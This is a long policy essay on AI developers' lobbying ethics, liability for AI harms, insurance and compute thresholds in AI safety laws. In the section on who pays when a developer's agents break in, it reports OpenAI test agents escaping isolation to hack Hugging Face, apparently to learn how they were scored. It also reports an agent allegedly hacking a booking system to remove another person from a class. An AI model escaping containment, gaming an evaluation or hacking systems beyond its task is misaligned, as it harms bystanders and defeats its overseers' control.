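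Campaign spending doesn't reliably win agreement, even from the candidates it supports. Leading the Future's super PAC spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that the PAC's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the PAC's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The public has also become more hostile to the industry as spending has risen. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

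A company that wants to prevent regulation needs much less influence than one that wants to pass it. A federal bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that it needs 60 votes in the Senate. An industry can therefore lose most of the races it spends money on and still block regulation by keeping the support of a few legislators. The ten victories by Public First's candidates do little to reduce this advantage.

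The evidence so far suggests that AI companies have bought a great deal of access and have some ability to delay or weaken laws, but nobody has measured how much. People can reasonably object to deception or secrecy without that measurement.

### Methods that no aim can justify

A developer that gives legislators figures it knows to be false wrongs them, even if the bill is bad, because it manipulates a decision that is theirs to make. Giving them a true figure chosen to mislead is wrong for the same reason, for instance citing an old model's passing test result when a newer model has failed. An honest mistake is different, but a developer that discovers one has to correct it with the people it misled.

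Concealing who is speaking is wrong for a related reason. If a researcher or citizens' group seems independent but depends on a developer's money, the audience will trust it more than it should. Disclosure may be too much to ask of people it would endanger, as with the NAACP's members in Alabama, but a large company or a billionaire donor can rarely claim that excuse.

Offering an official a job or a donation in return for a decision is also wrong whatever the decision, and so is threatening an official. A super PAC may openly support candidates who share its opinions, though the objection from political equality remains. But if it tells a sitting legislator that he will face an $8 million campaign unless he votes no, it threatens him and gives him a reason to vote no even if the bill is excellent. No public evidence shows that Leading the Future has made such a bargain with anyone, but a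 network that spends heavily against one sponsor of a safety law can have much the same effect on other legislators without contacting them.

Meeting officials privately, suggesting wording for rules, funding research and hiring former officials are not wrong in themselves. They become wrong when a company uses them to deceive or to trade favours, or when it withholds what critics would need to reply.

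These limits apply to supporters of regulation too. HR NEWS observes that the side calling for tougher rules has "its own donors and its own transparency problem". People who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe may feel that hiding a donor or frightening a legislator is justified if it helps prevent one. Their opponents, who believe that losing to China would be a catastrophe, can justify the same methods in the same way. Voters then have to choose between the two sides without knowing who funds either.

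## When may a developer oppose liability for harm its models cause?

A developer can lobby openly and truthfully and still ask for something it should not have. Requests for protection from lawsuits need especially good reasons, because other people would bear the losses. If an AI model helps a criminal shut down a hospital and the law stops the victims from suing the developer, the patients, the hospital or the taxpayers bear the damage.

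Under negligence, the developer pays for such losses only if the victims can prove it was careless, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. A liability cap limits how much it pays. A safe harbour protects it from certain claims if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan.

Liability compensates victims and gives a company a reason to treat their losses as its own. A company that must pay for a $100 million accident will spend up to $1 million to remove a 1% chance of causing it, which equals the expected loss to victims. Without liability, the accident is an externality, and the company may spend nothing to prevent it. On the market failures approach, a developer that opposes a liability rule therefore has to show that the rule would do more harm than good.

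### When a company cannot pay for the damage

Liability gives a company the right incentive only if the company has enough money to pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost other people billions, but the utility can lose no more than its assets, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

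Let x be what a company spends on care each year, p(x) the yearly chance of an accident, H the harm an accident would do and W the company's assets. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Society wants the company to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x) · H

Under strict liability and without insurance, the company instead minimises

x + p(x) · min(W, H)

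where min(W, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the company's assets exceed the harm, the two formulas are the same. If they don't, the company stops spending too soon. Society wants it to continue until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of expected harm, but the company stops when the last dollar saves it one dollar of expected payments. If its assets are a tenth of the harm, that last dollar is still preventing ten dollars of harm. (Shavell treats care as effort, so spending on it does not reduce W, and these formulas keep that simplification.)

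Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm to society falls from $5 billion a year to $2.5 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss falls only from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. It would spend $2 billion to save $0.25 billion, so it won't buy the safeguard.

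Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts would find it negligent to omit the safeguard, buying it eliminates the developer's expected payment, whereas under strict liability it only halves the payment. The table shows how much the safeguard saves developers of different sizes, in billions of dollars a year.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it pay to spend 2 on the safeguard? |
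|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | No |
| 300 | 1.5 | 3 | Only under negligence |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 5 | Yes, under either rule |

Negligence has a different weakness, because a developer that has bought the safeguard pays nothing towards the $2.5 billion of harm it can still expect to cause each year. It might release a model whose total benefits, after the cost of the safeguard, are only $1 billion a year, leaving society $1.5 billion a year worse off. Strict liability would discourage that release, but only if the developer could pay for the harm.

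### Do trillion-dollar valuations solve the problem?

The largest developers look much richer than the one with $50 billion in the example. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Axios' *Who pays when AI strays* (2026) quotes an investor who thought Anthropic could be worth $3 trillion. For the example's safeguard to pay for itself, a developer needs $400 billion under strict liability and $200 billion under negligence. If these valuations are anywhere near right, the biggest developers are not judgment-proof against a $500 billion harm in the way Shavell's utility was.

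But a valuation is mostly a guess about future profits, and a catastrophe could destroy it. Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion loses $1.2 trillion of that value as customers leave and governments shut down its models. At most $200 billion remains for victims who have lost $500 billion, and lenders may have first claim to some of it. The owners would lose everything, so they have a strong reason to prevent such an accident. A high valuation therefore does more to encourage care than to ensure compensation.

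The largest imaginable harms would exceed even these valuations. If the safeguard instead cut the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would still save society an expected $2.5 billion a year. But a developer worth $1.4 trillion would save only $0.7 billion under strict liability or $1.4 billion under negligence, so it would not spend the $2 billion the safeguard costs. A smaller company that trains or modifies a dangerous model can be unable to pay damages for much smaller harms.

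Even a rich developer can ignore a loss if the victims are unlikely to win in court. Under negligence, the $2 billion safeguard saves the largest developer in the table $5 billion a year if victims always sue and win. If they win less than 40% of the time, the safeguard costs more than it saves. So as developers grow richer, rules about evidence and proof start to matter more than the size of their assets, and a developer can weaken its liability considerably by lobbying on those rules alone.

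### Insurance, near misses and regulation

One remedy is to make developers buy insurance, because they have little reason to buy enough voluntarily. With the safeguard in place, a fair premium to insure the whole $500 billion would be $2.5 billion a year, but nine-tenths of that would cover losses that the developer with $50 billion would never have to pay.

If the law requires full insurance, an insurer that can check for the safeguard will charge $5 billion without it and $2.5 billion with it, so the developer saves $2.5 billion by spending $2 billion. If the insurer can't tell the difference, it charges the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than before, because it no longer risks its own assets. An insurer can easily confirm that Shavell's utility has installed a device, but not how well it trains its operators. Many AI safeguards are more like training,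 since an insurer can see that a filter exists without knowing whether it will stop a determined attacker.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is more hopeful. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. He argues that insurance could also correct other pressures on frontier developers, including the race for market share and overconfident founders. He accepts that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers or encourage clients to comply only superficially. He therefore proposes a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialist insurer that they own jointly. He would forbid a developer to rely on an insurer that it owns alone, since it would add no outside money and little outside scrutiny. Insurers would still struggle to cover $500 billion, far more than they normally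 offer a single company.

As another remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages to charge developers for near misses. Suppose a model would cause 100 small accidents for every $500 billion catastrophe of the same kind. The developer with $50 billion would leave $450 billion of the catastrophe's damage unpaid. If courts add $4.5 billion to the damages for each small accident, the developer pays the missing amount in advance. At a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, it can expect one small accident a year. The safeguard halves that number, which saves the developer $2.25 billion a year in punitive damages, on top of the $0.25 billion it already saved without them. The total saving is then the full $2.5 billion, which makes the safeguard worth buying.

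The arithmetic requires a court to estimate how many small accidents occur for each catastrophe, which nobody can do well. The extra damages also give developers a reason to hide small accidents. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional. An extra $4.5 billion for a $10 million loss would be 450 times the loss.

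A government can also regulate safety directly by requiring the safeguard. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares this with liability by asking who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But they may be unable to pay for the worst harms, and victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used, both of which favour regulation. The cost of inspecting every company often counts against regulation, but there are only a few frontier developers to inspect.

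Under regulation alone, a developer that complies with every requirement doesn't pay for the harm its models still cause, so it may release models that aren't worth the risk. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. A developer may argue that frontier AI is an exception. But it is opposing both if it tells one committee that lawsuits make testing rules unnecessary and then cites those rules to another committee as a reason to reject liability.

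### California's SB 1047

California came close to combining the two approaches in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. If a developer broke these rules and harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued. Courts could also have disregarded a corporate structure that affiliated companies had designed to avoid paying, one of the remedies Shavell suggests for the judgment-proof problem.

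Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. They would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and developers who lied about their compliance would have risked prosecution for perjury. They would also have created a state agency to oversee developers and let the attorney general seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm occurred.

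Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024, offering to support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the bill to drop the new agency and most enforcement that could happen before any harm, and instead hold developers liable if they took too little care and caused a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions were best, so fixed rules might require the wrong ones. Legislators removed the agency, the perjury provision and most of the penalties that could apply before harm, and replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, although he was not certain.

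OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter that the bill would slow innovation and might drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the most serious risks. Wiener replied that the letter criticised none of the bill's provisions, and that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its engineers lived. Meta argued that developers who publish their models for anyone to modify would become responsible for changes they could not control. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from founders who feared it would harm small companies. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, supported the bill.

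Meta objected to a problem that legislators could examine and perhaps fix by rewriting the relevant duty. OpenAI's Kwon gave a reason to prefer federal law, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so defeating SB 1047 would leave no equivalent rule for the time being. Some investors also warned that founders might go to prison. Wiener called this misleading because the perjury provision covered deliberate lies to the state, not failure to predict how somebody would misuse a model.

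Anthropic's proposal was public and specific, but it depended on the threat of lawsuits being strong enough. Investors valued the company at less than $20 billion at the time. That was more than enough to cover a $500 million cyberattack, among the smallest harms in the bill, so Anthropic would have had good reason to prevent one. But the $2 billion safeguard against a $500 billion catastrophe would have saved the company less than $0.2 billion a year, even under a negligence rule. Anthropic was right that developers knew more than regulators about which precautions worked, but its approach was weakest for the catastrophes that it and the bill's supporters feared most.

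Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. After the veto, Californians could still sue developers under ordinary negligence law. But victims would have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty of care, and courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses.

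A year later Anthropic backed SB 53, a milder Californian bill. It did so after reflecting on the lessons of SB 1047's failure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. SB 53, which became law, requires large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation but creates no new duty to compensate anyone.

### Requests to limit or extend liability since 2025

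Some later bills would expand developers' liability, and others would limit it. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would prevent people from suing a developer over an AI tool's error when a professional, such as a doctor, had used the tool to serve them. The developer would have to publish details of how the model worked, and it would lose its protection if it had acted recklessly. The doctor would remain liable, so an injured patient could usually still sue the doctor, who would usually have insurance.

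SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would exempt a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). The bill has made little progress since. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

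Under the bill, victims could sue a careless developer for negligence if its model did $10 million of damage, but not if the same carelessness caused a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a developer worth $1.4 trillion would therefore no longer save $5 billion by buying the safeguard. It would still want to protect its business, and a court might find it reckless if it knew about the danger and ignored it. But recklessness usually requires awareness of a risk, so the bill would also give developers a reason not to look too closely for risks.

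The best defence of SB 3444 is that one enormous judgment could bankrupt a useful company that had followed the accepted practices of its time. That would justify capping damages at a level high enough to matter, or protecting developers that met a demanding standard. It doesn't justify exempting negligent developers whose published plans might be poor.

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is also hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley suggested that people harmed by AI should be able to sue the companies responsible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked whether they couldn't already do so. That was a fair question about existing law, but SB 3444 would have limited their ability to sue over the worst harms.

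By contrast, Anthropic (2026) said in a policy framework published in June that complying with federal safety rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. In October, after critics attacked a federal bill that the company had drafted, its head of federal affairs said that the draft preserved state common law on liability (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have displaced some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. People suing for negligence may depend on the records those laws produce, so unless the federal rules produced records at least as good, the draft could have kept their right to sue but made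 it harder to use. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws.

Several proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people bring product-liability claims against developers under federal law. A broader Senate bill would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and would cover financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. It would also make contracts that waive these rights unenforceable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would cover defective designs and inadequate warnings. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated another draft with the same aim, according to Law360's *House,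 Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Other proposals mostly leave liability alone. A federal draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating the development of frontier models, but American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that states would keep their product-liability laws. Illinois legislators have approved a bill requiring annual safety audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that only public officials could enforce it, so a victim could not sue merely because a developer had skipped its audit.

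In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims over harm from AI easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who was steering it through the European Parliament, suspected pressure from industry lobbyists. A separate directive, which applies from December 2026, will treat software as a product and make it easier to claim compensation when a defect causes harm. It covers only individuals, so businesses will have to rely on other law to recover their losses.

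### Who pays when a developer's own agents break in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, which are models that can act on a computer by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

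Hugging Face took no part in the test, so it could not have priced the risk into a contract. Unless OpenAI volunteered to pay, Hugging Face would have to cover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage itself or go to court. To win a negligence claim, it would have to show that OpenAI had been careless in isolating its agents, and OpenAI held most of the evidence. The reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published would help, but a victim can't count on a developer to publish so much. Laws against hacking generally require intent, and courts have not settled whose intent counts when agents do something nobody asked for.

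Strict liability would be simpler because Hugging Face would have to prove only that the agents caused its loss. Similarly, a homeowner can recover from a demolition company whose explosives crack her walls, even if the company placed them carefully. OpenAI chose to run the test, controlled the agents and stood to learn from the results. If the test was worth running, it should still have been worth running if OpenAI had to pay for damage to bystanders.

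Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. But a business can do something useful and still compensate the people it harms. Demolition is useful too, and if its customers get the benefit, they should pay the full cost, including compensation for the people harmed.

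Two common objections to liability also don't apply to the breach. OpenAI can't blame a customer for misusing its product, because it was running the agents itself. A developer that finds "reasonable care" too vague should find strict liability clearer, because a court doesn't need to decide how careful the developer was. A developer that opposed strict liability for damage from its own tests would have to explain why the owner of the damaged system should pay for the damage.

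### Objections a developer can fairly raise

A developer may object to a bad liability rule. A duty to take "reasonable care" is vague when no one has settled what reasonable care involves. Judges and juries also assess decisions after an accident, when knowing the outcome can make a sensible decision look foolish. A developer might respond by spending $3 billion on precautions that prevent $1 billion of harm, or by abandoning a model that would have done far more good than harm. It can fairly ask for a clearer duty, perhaps a list of tests and safeguards that independent experts update. Removing the duty altogether would also make the law clear, but it would leave victims to bear the losses.

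Responsibility for other people's misuse is harder to settle. Google told the White House in March 2025 that a model's original developer often has little knowledge of, or control over, what its customers do with it. That is a good reason not to blame the developer when a bank ignores clear instructions and uses a chatbot to reject loan applications. The argument is weak when the developer could easily have prevented a foreseeable attack, for instance by making the model refuse obvious requests to write malicious software. The law should generally hold responsible whoever could most easily have prevented the harm, which may be more than one party.

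Liability can be as hard to assign for ordinary use as for misuse. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user had asked for something harmless, and the fault could lie with the model's developer, the company that turned it into an agent, or both.

When several companies share the blame, the law must also decide who pays if one of them is bankrupt. Suppose a victim loses $100 million, and a court finds a bankrupt customer 90% responsible and the developer 10%. Under joint and several liability, which the Senate bill would apply, the victim can collect the full $100 million from the developer. If the developer pays only for its share, the victim gets $10 million. A developer may reasonably object to paying for a customer's fault, but otherwise the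 blameless victim bears the remaining $90 million. The developer could support requiring customers who use its models for dangerous purposes to carry insurance, which would protect both the victim and the developer.

Overlapping lawsuits can make a developer pay more than the harm it caused. If it pays victims $10 million for their loss and then pays two states $10 million each for the same loss, it has an incentive to spend too much on prevention. It may fairly ask courts to count earlier payments or to hear related cases together. Asking to abolish private lawsuits because a state might sue is very different, since the state may decide not to sue, and any money it recovers may never reach the victims.

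The objection I would expect economists to press hardest concerns benefits that a developer cannot charge for.

Suppose that each year a model earns its developer $1 billion, causes $3 billion of expected harm, and gives researchers $10 billion worth of medical discoveries for free. Society gains $8 billion, but under strict liability the developer loses $2 billion and withdraws the model. That is a sound argument against making the developer bear the whole loss, but not for making the victims bear it, because the government could compensate them from the wider gains. A developer that relies on this argument should ask for a government compensation fund as well as relief from lawsuits, and should publish evidence of the benefits it claims.

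### What the public gets in return

A cap or safe harbour limits what future victims can recover, so whether a developer may ask for one depends largely on what it offers in return. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires a substantial exchange from American nuclear plant operators. It caps what they have to pay after an accident, but they must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if the damage exceeds that insurance. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion. After a serious accident, operators also give up many of their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. A federal regulator licenses and inspects every plant.

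Critics of the Act reply that an accident could cost far more than $16 billion, and that the cap therefore subsidises nuclear power at the expense of whoever would bear the rest. But victims of a smaller accident get money faster and more reliably than they would from an ordinary lawsuit, and their compensation doesn't depend on one company staying solvent.

SB 3444 would have given the public very little in return for protecting developers from liability. California already requires the largest developers to publish much of the same information. Under the bill's text, a developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for protection by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. OpenAI had signed the code for general-purpose models in 2025, so it could probably have gained protection in Illinois for a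 commitment it had already made in Europe. The bill didn't require anyone to check whether a developer's safeguards worked, and it included no fund for people who lost their right to sue.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that stalled in committee, would have given a developer a defence against some injury claims if a private body approved by the state had certified its safety practices. The public would have gained only if the certifiers were strict, but developers could have looked for a lenient one.

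The $2 billion safeguard gives a rough way to judge such exchanges. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets asks to cap its liability at $20 billion. Under strict liability, the cap cuts the safeguard's value to the developer from $0.25 billion a year to $0.1 billion, but the developer wouldn't have bought it even without the cap. If the developer accepts a legal duty to install the safeguard in return, society gains $2.5 billion a year in prevented harm for $2 billion, although victims of a catastrophe could recover $30 billion less. A levy on developers could build a fund to cover that $30 billion. For a developer worth $1.4 trillion, the same cap is a much larger favour. Without the cap, its potential liability would have made the safeguard worth buying, and it could owe victims up to $480 billion more.

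## Who should compute thresholds cover, and when does support for regulation shut out rivals?

Legislators use developers' size to decide which of them a safety law should cover. They have mostly measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies near a compute threshold therefore have a reason to lobby over where legislators set it.

### How to estimate training compute

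Engineers use a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the model.

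A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 10% below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Another 2 trillion tokens would take the model over the threshold, as would 2 × 10²⁴ operations of later training, for example on practice tasks with rewards for good answers. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could leave out some of the data and probably lose little performance.

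For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token takes about as much compute as the model in the example, though it has ten times as many parameters.

### Where the lines are

Under the EU's AI Act, a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act has no revenue test for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

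California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). Its heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The amended RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, uses the same two tests. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but legislators switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so a rich company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its model into a subsidiary with no revenue.

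Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes tiers above a basic threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and a very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, all measured over three years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte.

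Anthropic published its preferred test in June 2026. It would cover a developer whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The table applies these tests to four imaginary developers, whose revenue all comes from AI.

| Developer | EU | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
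|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 9 × 10²⁴ operations, $40 million revenue, $60 million research | No | No | No | No |
| Open-model company: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $200 million revenue, $400 million research | Yes | No | No | No |
| New laboratory: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 million revenue, $2 billion research | Yes | Lighter duties only | Lighter duties only | Yes |
| Technology giant: 5 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion research | Yes | Yes | Yes, top tier | Yes |

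The new laboratory has trained a larger model than the open-model company and can afford to check its model, but it has little to sell yet. The American revenue tests would exempt it from most duties, although its lack of customers is a poor guide to what would happen if somebody stole the model.

### What companies have asked for

Anthropic's requests are the easiest to judge because they include numbers. Its 2025 proposal set the threshold at about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Its 2026 proposal raises the revenue threshold to $500 million, which would exempt more medium-sized companies but still cover Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the other largest developers. Anthropic also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least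 once a year, and says a test based on models' capabilities may eventually be needed because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

The compute threshold in SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would instead have put exempt developers at a disadvantage, because they would not have received the bill's protection from lawsuits. Whether a threshold favours small companies therefore depends on whether the law burdens or benefits the developers it covers.

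Companies that publish their models for others to modify have a particular worry about compute thresholds, because SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. If a start-up spends almost nothing to adapt an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then on one reading of the text, the start-up now has a model above the threshold. The revenue test would spare it the heavier duties in any case, so that test is more valuable than the compute threshold to businesses that build on open models. The wider open-source exemption that companies sought in the EU's AI Act could have exempted a very large company that publishes its models as well as a volunteer project, because developers of any size can publish their models.

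Many investors would prefer to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. After California enacted SB 53, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that the law took account of start-ups' needs. But he objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought could entrench the biggest ones. A law that regulated only uses would exempt all developers, including the biggest, for their work on the model itself. The duties would fall on whoever applied the model, such as a hospital or start-up.

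That arrangement can go wrong even if officials enforce it well. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular purpose. It finds that a badly designed minimum safety requirement can reduce overall safety, because the original developer may rely on the adapting company's legal duty and invest less in safety itself. The result is theoretical, so it shows only that this can happen. Still, an investor who asks for rules on uses should explain why the original developer would not invest less in safety.

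In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) take the opposite view from the investors. They want laws to cover large developers as organisations, instead of particular models or uses. This would suit duties that concern a whole company, such as protecting its models from theft. Developers would also find it harder to avoid the rules by training a slightly smaller model.

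Trade groups have tended to ask for rules proportionate to risk without saying how to measure proportionality. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March 2026 against an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk". Hardly anyone favours rules out of proportion to risk, so until a group says which developers the rules should cover, legislators can't tell whether it wants to protect start-ups or its largest members.

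### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Critics of compute thresholds point out that engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it once covered. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

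Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it some of the same abilities with less compute. Developers can also use more compute for inference, the computation a finished model does to answer a question, for example by having the model reason at length or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the main threshold laws and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

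In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explains that inference scaling could undermine compute thresholds, because a model below one might perform as well as a model above it if given enough inference. But he also notes that many current techniques stop helping after a point, and that going further takes substantial research. Using 100,000 times the usual inference compute on a model as old as GPT-4 might waste most of that compute.

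Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect measure. They use it as what *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) calls an "initial filter", to pick out models for closer examination without assuming that all of them are dangerous. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. Compute is also easy to count, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that regulators can detect large amounts of it because few companies make the necessary chips. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

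This reply is a good defence of using compute to decide whom to examine, but not of using it to decide who is safe. Just as a hospital that screens patients over 50 still treats a 40-year-old with symptoms, a law with a compute threshold needs some way to reach a model below it that shows signs of danger. In Europe, the Commission can do this by designating such models.

The proposed fixes have drawbacks too. Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ operations but adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from extra inference. That would bring the start-up in the table under the law. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting inference as well as training, and cites a report that models already use about four times as much compute for inference as for training. But most inference happens after release and depends on what customers ask for, so a developer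 can't know the total when it has to decide whether to comply.

A law can close such gaps and still exempt small companies by combining a low compute threshold with a test of revenue or spending, as Anthropic proposes. But it would then miss a small company with a dangerous model, which was Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047. If dangerous models were cheap to build, legislators would have to either burden small companies or leave some of the danger unregulated, even with better measurement.

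A law can allow its compute thresholds to change. According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but the summary lists no power to lower them. Raising the thresholds would help if computing became so cheap that ordinary companies crossed them, but not if technical progress made dangerous models possible below them. A developer that wants the thresholds to follow the evidence should support a power to move them in both directions, even though a change might later bring that developer under the law.

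### How regulation can benefit the companies it regulates

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971, arguing that industries buy regulation from politicians with votes and money. In return, an industry may get subsidies, fixed prices or barriers against new competitors. Stigler concluded that regulation generally comes about because the industry wants it, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). One of his tests compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits partly followed the strength of the interests on each side, such as farmers who owned trucks and railroads that competed with trucking.

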